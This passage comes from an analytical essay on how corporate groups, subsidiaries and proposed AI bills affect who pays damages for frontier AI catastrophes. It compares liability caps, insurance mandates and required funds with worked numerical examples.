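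The plaintiffs in one of the December cases, *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, make a similar allegation about OpenAI's partner Microsoft. They claim that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a safety board the two companies shared, although it knew OpenAI had cut the testing short. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the risk for any partner with a formal say in releases.

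A plaintiff can name a company without a good case against it, and a court may later dismiss the claim. These cases also concern harm to individuals, which a large developer can afford to pay for, so nobody has had to argue over which company's assets can be used to pay damages. That dispute would arise only after an accident large enough to bankrupt the company most directly responsible.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

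xAI, which makes the Grok models and runs the social network X, provides the clearest evidence of how a frontier developer fits into a larger group. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the deal told Reuters that Musk had decided to keep xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary instead of fully merging it with SpaceX. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) explains that this kept xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's. At the time, European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised deepfakes of real women and children.

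SpaceX used a triangular merger, in which the buyer forms an intermediate company to merge with the target, so that the target ends up as a subsidiary. According to Reuters' sources, the arrangement had two other advantages:

- xAI's shareholders could put off paying tax until they sold the SpaceX shares they received.
- The group avoided any duty to repay xAI's bondholders early because of a change in ownership. One analyst thought the debt contracts might have allowed the deal anyway, since Musk controlled both companies.

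In this case separation seems to have saved the group money, so SpaceX might have chosen the structure even without concerns about liability. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that protecting shareholders from liability was "a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary. But he had no stated role in the deal, and neither company commented. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) warned that all information about the structure was indirect or speculative because both companies were private.

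The available evidence shows that protection from xAI's liabilities was one benefit of the structure. It doesn't show that SpaceX moved hazardous AI work into a thinly funded company to leave victims with less. xAI was already a separate company with its own liabilities, and people with claims against it could not have collected from SpaceX before the deal either. The evidence also doesn't show why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta chose their corporate structures.

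xAI's creditors may even have gained. Some of its bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before the merger and 113.5 cents just afterwards. Investors apparently expected SpaceX to help xAI pay its debts, although the structure kept those debts separate. SpaceX might also help xAI pay accident victims, to protect the reputation of its AI business, but that would be its choice.

### What the filings leave unclear

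On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", as quoted in Bernama's *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company* (2026). If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, it would take on xAI's debts and lose the protection that Reuters described. Such a merger would suggest that limiting liability was not the group's main reason for keeping xAI separate.

It isn't clear that SpaceX has carried out the plan. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors dated 1 June, still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. In July, xAI took the name SpaceXAI and a new logo, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), but a company can change its brand and still exist as a legal company.

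Ownership of the data centers matters too, because people with claims against xAI could seize one only if xAI or one of its subsidiaries owned it. In the same document, SpaceX calls the huge Colossus site in Memphis "our flagship data center", but it defines "our" to include every company in the group, so the phrase doesn't identify the legal owner.

SpaceX also warned investors that official inquiries into Grok's sexualised images could expose SpaceX to lawsuits and liability, The Jerusalem Post reported. SpaceX uses its name for both the parent company and the whole group, so the warning would be accurate even if only xAI were liable. It is therefore not necessarily an admission that the parent might have to pay. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) describes the risks from new AI laws as falling particularly on the xAI subsidiary.

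Investors can tolerate ambiguity about which company in a group does what, because their shares depend on the results of the whole group. But a victim would need to know which company trained the model, which one owned the computers, and how much each could pay.

### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay if a court held them liable for about $20 billion. He chose that amount because it was roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. The table summarises his answers, which rely on figures from mid-2025 or earlier.

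| Company | Could it pay $20 billion? | Trout's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Almost certainly | Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI | Uncertain | Investors valued it at $300 billion, but it lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 and would need them to put in more money |
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless it could raise the money | Annualised revenue of about $2 billion and few physical assets |
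| xAI | More likely than the other startups | Musk's personal wealth and the Colossus computers |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Probably not | Annualised revenue below $1 billion each and few physical assets |

The figures for the fastest-growing companies are badly out of date. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs $15 billion a year, more than seven times the annual revenue that Trout reported. A company that can take on such a contract has access to far more money than he assumed. But the contract is also a debt, and doesn't itself add to what victims could collect.

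xAI's position has changed even more. Trout cited a valuation of $80 billion, and the merger valued the company at $250 billion. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it listed on the stock exchange in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). That is nearly four times the amount in Trout's test, although SpaceX was not profitable and lost $4.9 billion in 2025.

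However, SpaceX raised that money, and people harmed by xAI may not be able to reach it. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions in debt and little revenue at the time of the deal. It had inherited $12 billion of debt from X, and the combined company had borrowed at least $5 billion more. Axios reports that the AI unit, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If xAI alone were liable for $20 billion, victims would have to compete with its lenders for its assets.

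Trout's figures for Alphabet and Meta raise the same issue, because they describe entire groups. A group can have hundreds of billions in assets while the subsidiary that trains its models has very little. His test therefore shows that the richest groups could pay if the companies holding their wealth were liable, but not that victims could collect from those companies.

Trout also counted Musk's fortune as a reason to think xAI could pay, but limited liability means Musk would not have to contribute. The Colossus chips, which he valued at roughly $4 billion if xAI owned them, would cover a fifth of a $20 billion award. A startup's valuation is the price investors put on its future profits, so it could fall after a disaster, just when the startup needed to sell shares to pay its victims.

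Trout concluded that being judgment-proof was not the industry's most important problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He gave more weight to the race for market share and to competitors' ability to copy a company's safety research without paying for it. He also pointed to overconfident founders and to the damage that one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation. He thought Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies always had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

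This is a reasonable argument about developers as they were organised in 2025. If fear of losing to a competitor drives a company's decisions, putting more of its assets at risk may not change them much. But Trout considered how well current developers could pay. A group that moved its training into a company with $500 million would make the problem he set aside much more severe. His $20 billion is also a limit on insurance, not an estimate of the worst harm AI could do. The harm in Ramakrishnan's example is ten times as large, and even some of the richest groups might struggle to pay for it in full.

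## How AI bills treat affiliates and parent companies

If an accident today bankrupted a subsidiary that trains AI models, the victims would have to rely on the general rules of negligence and veil piercing to reach the parent company. Several frontier AI bills would change or add to those rules. How a bill affects a corporate group depends on which company counts as the developer and how the bill treats affiliates (companies where one controls the other or both have the same owner).

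Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would regulate developers nationally. The Future of Life Institute has two model bills that any state could adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would instead excuse developers from liability for some catastrophes.

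To compare them, suppose a corporate group forms a subsidiary with $50 million. The subsidiary trains a frontier model on rented computers while the parent pays the subsidiary's expenses each month and sells access to the model. The model then carries out a cyberattack that nobody ordered, causing $2 billion in property damage. If victims can claim only against the subsidiary, they collect at most 2.5 cents per dollar of damage.

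| Bill | Who counts as the developer | Are affiliates added together? | Would the parent owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The company that performs the initial training | No | Only if the group arranged its companies to avoid liability |
| FRONTIER Act | A company that trained the model or initiated its training | Yes, their revenue and AI spending | The bill creates no claim for damages |
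| ARCH Act | A company that ran or directed the training and controls a frontier model, plus affiliates that manage AI work day to day | No | Yes, if it managed AI work day to day |
| Product Liability Act | As in the ARCH Act, but either training or control is enough | No | Probably, if the model was defective |
| SB 3444 | A company that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training | No | The bill creates no claim and may remove existing ones |

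### SB 1047 and companies arranged to avoid liability

Under SB 1047, the subsidiary in the example would have been the developer, because it did the initial training. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing to train. The developer's size didn't matter, so a corporate group couldn't have escaped regulation by training the model in a small company.

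California's attorney general could have sued the developer for damages. After a first violation that caused harm, the state could also have claimed a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost. If that cost was $1 billion, the penalty alone could have reached $100 million, twice what the subsidiary owned.

A further clause dealt with developers that couldn't pay. It required courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliates jointly and severally liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them. A court first had to reach two conclusions:

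- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

The clause was already in the text that the California Legislature amended on 16 April 2024, but its second part then covered only penalties and injunctions. The final version added damages, required the affiliates' own steps to have caused the problem, and limited the courts' power to "the maximum extent allowed by law". The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), so no court ever applied the clause.

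The clause in SB 1047 would have filled the gap that fraudulent transfer law leaves for companies that start with little money. A court could have looked at why the group formed the company and whether the company could pay. Thin funding is rarely enough for ordinary veil piercing, but it would have been strong evidence for the second part of the test.

The first part would have been much harder to prove. Every subsidiary limits its parent's liability to some extent, so the word "unreasonably" presumably allowed ordinary corporate structures. The attorney general would have needed evidence of the group's purpose, like the bankers' presentations in the Kerr-McGee case. A group would have had a respectable defence if it could point to tax savings or existing debt contracts, as SpaceX reportedly could when it bought xAI.

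Even a successful case would have had a limited effect on other lawsuits, because the clause applied to the attorney general's claims under the bill. To recover from the parent, a business that sued the subsidiary for ordinary negligence after the cyberattack would still have had to pierce the corporate veil in the usual way or prove that the parent itself was negligent.

The attorney general might also have argued that the parent was a developer. The April text defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which would have included a parent that owned the weights. The final version narrowed this to whoever performed the training, but it defined a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so a parent that helped train the model might still have counted. A parent that only sold access to the trained model would not have counted.

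### Counting affiliates without making them pay

California and New York have since enacted other laws on frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the Daily Herald describes as similar in most ways to the other two. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the state's attorney general can enforce each law, and none gives private citizens a right to sue. To claim damages from either company, victims in the example would have to sue under ordinary tort law.

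The FRONTIER Act would count a developer and its affiliates together, but only to decide how strictly to regulate the developer. It defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This total includes both the original training and any later training the developer adds, so a company that continued training someone else's model would have to count the computing already used.

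The heavier duties depend on the size of the whole group over the previous three years:

- If a developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, the developer is "large". It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.
- If they had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, the developer is "very large". It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

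Suppose the parent in the example had revenue of $6 billion over those three years and the group spent $12 billion on AI. The new subsidiary would then count as very large, although it had no customers and only $50 million. Without the rule on affiliates, the group could avoid the strictest duties by training each model in a new company.

The rule uses the parent's revenue to determine which duties the subsidiary has, but it doesn't make the parent liable for the subsidiary's debts. Limited liability still protects the parent unless the law contains a separate provision that removes this protection, as SB 1047 did.

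The difference would matter as soon as the subsidiary broke the rules. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. At the maximum rate, one continuing violation would use up the subsidiary's $50 million in 50 days. The bill gives the government no claim against the parent for penalties beyond that amount.

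Emergency orders would affect the parent more directly. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors and would normally cover modified copies of the model, so the group couldn't avoid it by giving a copy to another subsidiary. If the parent kept selling access, it would owe up to $10 million a day for its own violation. But that money would go to the government, and the parent still wouldn't owe victims anything for what the subsidiary had done.

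The bill's definition of an affiliate may also be too narrow. It covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the training company directly. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a court might well read the definition more broadly. But a parent facing a penalty of $10 million a day would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

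The FRONTIER Act creates no claim for damages against developers. It would also make licensed verification organisations immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries due to their wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more organisations to assess models, but the businesses damaged by the cyberattack would have no claim against an organisation that had carelessly approved the subsidiary's safety measures.

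Under the bill, states could keep their general tort law. They couldn't impose new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but the ban wouldn't cover compensation. A state could therefore probably still adopt a liability law such as the ARCH Act, although courts might have to decide whether some details, such as duties to keep test records, conflicted with the federal rules.

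### The Future of Life Institute's management test

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. If several developers contributed to the model, each would owe the full amount and could then seek a share from the others.

The definition of a developer also covers any company that controls the one that trained the model, or is under common control with it, "through day-to-day managerial authority" over AI development, training, evaluation or release. It excludes passive investors, lenders and licensors who don't have that authority. So the parent's liability in the example would depend on who managed the work.

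If the parent's executives ran the training team and decided when to release the model, the parent would be a developer. Victims could claim the whole $2 billion from it without having to prove that the group had meant to avoid liability. That is a considerable advantage over SB 1047's clause, because it's usually easier to prove who gave instructions than why someone set up a company.

If the subsidiary's own managers made those decisions, the parent would probably owe nothing under the ARCH Act. The bill exempts companies that merely resell or provide access to a model, and an affiliate loses that exemption only if it meets the same test of day-to-day management. Victims would be limited to the subsidiary's $50 million, unless they had a claim against the parent under other law.

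A group that wanted to protect its parent would probably choose something in between. The subsidiary might run the training, for example, while the parent's board approved each major release. Release is one of the decisions on the bill's list, but the bill doesn't settle whether a few approvals a year amount to "day-to-day" authority. The victims could argue that the board's approval was the most important safety decision, and the parent could reply that boards routinely approve a subsidiary's big projects.

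The ARCH Act's test resembles the one in *Bestfoods*. After that decision, plants whose parents were newly protected from liability did less to prevent pollution. The ARCH Act would start from a different position because a frontier developer's parent is not currently strictly liable for catastrophes. But it would also give a parent a reason to keep its own experts out of the subsidiary's safety decisions.

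The Product Liability Act would make it much harder for the parent in the example to avoid liability. Under the ARCH Act, unless a company is an affiliate with managerial authority, it counts as a developer only if it ran or directed a frontier model's training and also controls the model. Either one is enough to make a company a manufacturer under the Product Liability Act. A parent that ran the model on its own servers to sell access would probably "maintain" or "control" it, and so be a manufacturer even if it had no part in the training.

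A parent that didn't count as a developer could still be liable as a distributor, which includes any company that licenses or resells a frontier model or provides access to it. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own acts or omissions were a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. The bill also covers harm far smaller than a catastrophe, but victims would have to prove that the model was defective. Under the ARCH Act, they would only have to prove that it caused the harm.

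The group could respond by moving the sales into a second subsidiary. The parent would then only own shares in the two companies, and victims would have to show that it managed the companies' AI work day to day.

Neither model bill requires a developer to carry insurance or hold minimum assets. The ARCH Act's findings describe catastrophic harms as too large for victims or downstream companies to absorb or insure against. That is a good reason to make developers liable, but a developer with $50 million couldn't absorb such harms either.

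### A conditional shield in Illinois

SB 3444 would remove a developer's liability for "critical harms", in which a frontier model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The cyberattack in the example would probably qualify.

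A developer would owe nothing for such a harm if it had met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model, with a summary of its risk assessments.

A developer wouldn't need the two documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

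SB 3444 would create a conditional shield rather than a cap like the one for nuclear accidents. A developer would owe nothing if it met the bill's conditions, and its liability would be unlimited if it didn't. For property damage, the shield would begin at $1 billion. A careless developer whose model caused $990 million of damage could therefore owe all of it, while one whose model caused $1 billion in the same way could owe nothing. Near the threshold, a developer would have an incentive to prove that the damage was greater than the victims claimed.

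SB 3444 doesn't mention parents or affiliates. In the example, the subsidiary trained the model, so it could use the shield. The parent sold access, but it would count as a developer only if it had initiated the training or had trained another frontier model. If it had done neither, victims could still sue it for its own negligence, even if the shield meant the subsidiary owed them nothing. A group that trained and sold the model through one company would avoid this problem, so the bill would give a group that expected to meet the shield's conditions a reason not to split the work.

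OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, testified that a patchwork of state rules could "create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication relaying reports by *Wired* and *Politico*. She argued that state laws could be useful if they helped bring about consistent federal rules. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

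*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed Illinois bill SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for some harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically holds a company liable whatever its state of mind. SB 3444 would require victims to prove intent or recklessness, which she thought would be very hard.

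Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, described the conditions as very weak in exchange for almost total protection. The text largely supports his view. The developer writes its own protocol, which has to include only a high-level summary of its testing and safeguards, and it may redact parts of both documents. No independent party has to check whether the protocol is adequate. A developer that faithfully followed a poor protocol could therefore cause a catastrophe through ordinary carelessness and owe nothing.

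OpenAI's argument for consistent rules is reasonable, since developers release the same models in every state. But it supports common safety standards better than it supports removing victims' claims, because a state could adopt the standards and keep its negligence law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring developers to carry insurance instead. In the example, insurance would help victims more than most of the affiliate rules would, because the subsidiary would have more than its $50 million to pay them.

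Senator Bill Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, wrote to *Politico* in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and had not passed the Senate by mid-July. Even if Illinois enacted it, the law and its liability shield would stop applying once a federal law set overlapping requirements for frontier developers, which the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly do.

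## A statutory cap compared with a thinly funded company

A legislature can explicitly cap a company's liability by setting a maximum. Putting hazardous work in a thinly funded company creates an implicit cap, because victims can collect only what that company has. Either way, someone else bears the harm above the cap. But owners choose the size of an implicit cap and have a strong incentive to keep it small, whereas a legislature can set an explicit cap high enough to keep companies careful. An explicit cap also reduces what a corporate group gains by moving hazardous work into a separate company. Victims may therefore be better off with an explicit cap than with unlimited liability that the group can easily avoid.

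### When a cap keeps the group together

The worked example at the start can show when this happens. A group with $5 billion could cause $1 billion of harm, and spending $5 million on care would cut the probability of that harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the owners' expected cost was $15 million if the group kept the work and took care, and $1 million if it moved the work to a company with $50 million and took none. Those figures exclude the cost of separating. If separating costs $12 million, the owners' total expected cost from doing so is $13 million, which is still less than $15 million, so the group separates and takes no care.

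Suppose the law caps liability at $600 million. If the group keeps the work, its expected cost falls to $11 million with care (the $5 million plus 1% of $600 million) and $12 million without. Separating the work still costs $13 million, because the cap is far above the $50 million that the separate company can lose. The group therefore keeps the work and takes care.

A cap can also be too high or too low.

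| Cap | Whole group, no care | Whole group, with care | Separate company, no care | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $15 million | $13 million | Separates, takes no care |
| $900 million | $18 million | $14 million | $13 million | Separates, takes no care |
| $600 million | $12 million | $11 million | $13 million | Stays whole, takes care |
| $400 million | $8 million | $9 million | $13 million | Stays whole, takes no care |

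To find the range of caps that work, let C be the cap in millions of dollars. The whole group takes care if

5 + 0.01 × C < 0.02 × C,

which means that C must be more than 500. It prefers to stay whole and take care if

5 + 0.01 × C < 13,

which means that C must be less than 800. Any cap between $500 million and $800 million therefore does both.

The victims gain more from the $600 million cap than the owners do. Without the cap, expected harm is $20 million and the victims can expect to collect $1 million, so they bear $19 million. With it, expected harm is $10 million and they can expect to collect $6 million, so they bear $4 million. The cap therefore makes the victims $15 million better off on average, and the owners $2 million better off.

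However, a legislature would have trouble finding the right cap. The lower limit depends on the cost of care, and the upper limit depends on the costs of both care and separation. The group knows these costs much better than the legislature does. If care cost $7 million instead of $5 million, the group would take care only under a cap above $700 million, but it would both take care and keep the hazardous work in the same company only under a cap below $600 million, so no cap would work.

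### When separation is cheap

If separation costs only $5 million, the owners pay $6 million in total when they separate. A cap below $300 million would keep the group whole, since 2% of $300 million is $6 million, but the group would take no care. Under a cap above $300 million, the group would separate, although a cap above $500 million would make it take care if it stayed whole. No cap alone can both keep the group whole and make it take care.

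The lowest cap that makes the group careful is $500 million, and staying whole under that cap costs it $10 million. The group will then stay whole only if separating costs the owners more than $10 million, which requires separation costs above $9 million. If separation costs are above $14 million, the group stays whole without any cap. A cap alone is therefore useful only when separation costs are between $9 million and $14 million.

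Frontier AI may well fall below that range. For example, SpaceX seems to have saved money by keeping xAI as a subsidiary when it bought the company. Moving a research team out of a parent could cost much more than keeping an acquired company separate, but a legislature still shouldn't count on separation being expensive.

Required funds (insurance, a bond or other proof of ability to pay) work better when separation is cheap. Suppose the law leaves liability unlimited but demands proof of $600 million from anyone who runs the activity. The whole group can meet this requirement with its own $5 billion. The separate company has $50 million, so it must insure the other $550 million. If it takes care, it spends $5 million on care and $5.5 million on a fair premium, and can expect to lose $500,000 of its own money, for a total of $11 million. Separation costs another $5 million, which makes $16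 million, against $15 million for the whole group. So the group stays whole, takes care, and owes victims the full $1 billion after an accident.

If separation cost only $2 million, the group would separate despite the requirement, because its total cost would be $13 million instead of $15 million. But the separate company would still take care, because failing to do so would raise its own total cost from $11 million to $12 million. Victims would collect $600 million instead of $50 million.

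### Whether premiums reflect care

This result depends on insurers charging careful companies less. In the example, the insurer charges $5.5 million if the company takes care and $11 million if it doesn't.

Suppose the insurer can't tell whether the company takes care. A cautious insurer would assume that it doesn't and charge $11 million. The company would then have almost no reason to take care, but separating would cost the owners $17 million in total, so the group would still stay whole. If the insurer instead charged $5.5 million regardless of care, the separate company would skip the care, and the owners' total would be only $11.5 million, including the separation cost. The group would then separate, and the insurer would lose an average of $5.5 million on the policy.

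Trout thinks insurers may well charge too little if the law lets many of them compete for this business. Companies entering a new market often keep prices low to win customers and collect data on losses, and he expects the underpricing to be worse if financially weak insurers can compete.

Insurers' record elsewhere is mixed. In studies of pollution that Trout reviews, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent releases. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and adjusts each premium to what the inspectors find. Inspecting and pricing are easier because it insures a small number of similar plants. Insurers priced terrorism badly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were unprepared for business closures during the COVID-19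 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers handle rare risks fairly well if they have thought of them, but poorly otherwise.

Frontier AI could be difficult on both counts. The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI companies from unsafe ones. Trout agrees that the problem is serious but replies that a government agency would face it too, because nearly all the expertise is inside the industry.

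A law could instead require the company to hold the money itself, so that its own assets are at stake and no insurer has to judge how careful it is. According to Trout, economic theory has conflicting results on whether this is better than insurance. Asset requirements may be better if the company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance if the company mainly controls how much harm an accident does.

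### Four regimes compared

The table combines the two measures, with both the cap and the required funds set at $600 million. It assumes that premiums reflect care. The separate company's costs exclude the cost of separating, so the difference between the two cost columns is the most a group would pay to separate.

| Regime | Owners' cost if whole | Owners' cost if separate | The group separates if this costs less than | Who takes care | What victims collect |
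|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no required funds | $15 million | $1 million | $14 million | Only a whole group | $1 billion from a whole group, $50 million from a separate company |
| Cap only | $11 million | $1 million | $10 million | Only a whole group | $600 million or $50 million |
| Required funds only | $15 million | $11 million | $4 million | Either | $1 billion or $600 million |
| Cap and required funds | $11 million | $11 million | Nothing | Either | $600 million from either |

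Required funds reduce the incentive to separate more than the cap does. They raise the cost of the separate company from $1 million to $11 million, while the cap lowers the cost of the whole group by $4 million. With both in place, the group has no liability reason to separate, and victims collect the same amount if it separates for another reason. American law has roughly this arrangement for the nuclear industry, although most of the money there is promised for later.

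Whether to add a cap to required funds is harder to decide. If separation costs more than $4 million, the group would have stayed together anyway, so the cap only reduces what victims collect by $400 million. If separation costs less, victims collect $600 million with or without the cap. In this example, a cap adds nothing for victims once the required funds are large enough to ensure care. It could still help them indirectly if insurers refused to offer $600 million of cover to a company with unlimited liability, or if investors would not finance a useful activity without a cap.

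The amount of the required funds matters more than their form. If the separate company had to hold $100 million, it would still have an expected cost of only $2 million and no reason to take care. The Texas bonds reduced the number of abandoned wells, but they were small enough that a buyer could still profit by leaving wells unplugged.

### What a cap gives up

Under a $600 million cap, the group has no reason to reduce harm that exceeds the cap. Suppose that $1 million of equipment would limit the harm from an accident to $700 million. If the group is already taking care, the equipment would reduce expected harm by $3 million, so with unlimited liability the group would buy it. Under the cap, the group would not buy it, because it would owe $600 million for an accident with or without the equipment. For the same reason, a developer could neglect a system for quickly shutting down every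 running copy of a model.

A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. With unlimited liability, the whole group would pay up to $10 million for care that halves the probability of an accident. Under the cap, it would pay only up to $6 million. The group might also take up an activity that isn't worth its risks. Suppose the activity earned $13 million before any accident costs. With unlimited liability, the whole group would give it up, because the expected cost is $15 million. Under the cap, it would go ahead and expect a profit of $2 million.

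The example has so far assumed that victims can never reach the parent. In practice, a court might pierce the corporate veil or find that the parent was itself negligent. Suppose there is a 25% chance of this after an accident, and that separation costs $12 million. Without a cap, the owners' expected loss from the separate company rises by $4.75 million, bringing the total to $17.75 million. The group would rather stay whole at $15 million, and would do so at any chance above about 11%. The cap's only effect would then be to reduce what victims collect from $1 billion to $600 million.

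If separation costs $5 million, the group separates and takes no care with or without the cap, despite the same 25% chance of losing the protection. Victims would collect $50 million if the parent escaped liability. If the parent were held liable, they would collect $1 billion without the cap and $600 million with it. The cap would therefore reduce their average recovery from $287.5 million to $187.5 million without making anyone more careful.

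A legislature could avoid that outcome by offering the cap only to companies that prove they have the required funds. A group that ran the activity through a company with $50 million would then keep its implicit cap, but the statutory cap would not protect the parent if a court held it liable.

### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout proposes compulsory insurance to ensure that funds are available to pay for harm from frontier AI. Only the few developers at the very frontier would need it, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would provide roughly $2 billion or more in coverage and would have to include risks that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

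He prefers this to a broader mandate covering many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Under the broader mandate, he expects insurers to wait for claims instead of studying the risks beforehand. Large policies for a few companies would give an insurer more reason to examine each company closely.

Nobody would sell such a policy on present terms. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, as nuclear operators eventually did. If the developers couldn't agree, the government would make insurers pool the risk, as it did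 to create American Nuclear Insurers.

Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent. Big companies often use captives because they are cheaper than outside insurers and share the parent's interests. Trout objects that a captive would also share the parent's blind spots and do little to correct its overconfidence or haste to beat competitors. For similar reasons, he rejects letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead.

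Asset partitioning is another reason to bar captives. Suppose the separate company in the example bought its $550 million policy from a captive with $100 million. After the accident, victims would collect $50 million from the company and $100 million from the captive. The group would have met the insurance requirement by having one thinly funded company insure another. Insurance regulators set minimum capital for captives, but Trout notes that captives face much less pressure to maintain their credit ratings than insurers that have to attract outside customers.

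With captive insurers barred, the insurance mandate should still work if a group moves its frontier AI work into a new company, as long as the mandate applies to whoever trains or runs a frontier model. The new company would have to buy the same policy. If the law instead covered only listed large developers or companies above a certain revenue, a new subsidiary could fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act's rule of counting affiliates together would fix this.

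The type of policy matters too, because a subsidiary may close before the harm appears. An occurrence policy covers anything that happened while it was in force, even if victims claim decades later, whereas a claims-made policy covers only claims made before it expires or within an agreed extension. If a thief used stolen weights three years after the subsidiary closed, a lapsed claims-made policy would probably pay nothing.

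A larger worry is that $2 billion may be too little to make a company take much more care. In Ramakrishnan's example of a model that could do $200 billion of harm, a company with $500 million took no precautions. Adding a $2 billion policy, with a premium that reflected the company's care, would put $2.5 billion at stake. The company would then choose the basic safety regime, at a total cost of $35 million, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 2% to 1%. It would choose the advanced regime only with more than $8 billion at stake, and the comprehensive regime only with more than $37.5 billion, which is far above the $20 billion limit on insurance in Trout's test.

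Besides adjusting its prices, an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards, and it may fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. But its loss is limited to the amount of the policy, so its financial interest in preventing a $200 billion disaster is limited to that amount too.

Trout also suggests that lawmakers could reduce premiums by capping liability or by making the developer the only party that victims can sue, as nuclear law does. He thinks a high cap would do little damage because liability beyond a certain level of harm would probably prompt few further precautions. Judging by the figures above, that level could be higher than anyone can insure. Making the developer exclusively liable would be riskier still if the developer could be a subsidiary, because victims would lose their negligence claim against the parent, which may be worth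 far more than the insurance policy.

### Rivals that pay for each other's accidents

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, all the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as the computing power it used, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The plan is modeled on American state funds that pay the customers of insolvent insurers.

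The main attraction is that companies would have a reason to watch each other. They might share safety tools, agree on minimum practices and outside audits, or form a mutual that charged careless members more. Friedman thinks companies are in a better position than regulators to do this because they understand the technology and can act quickly.

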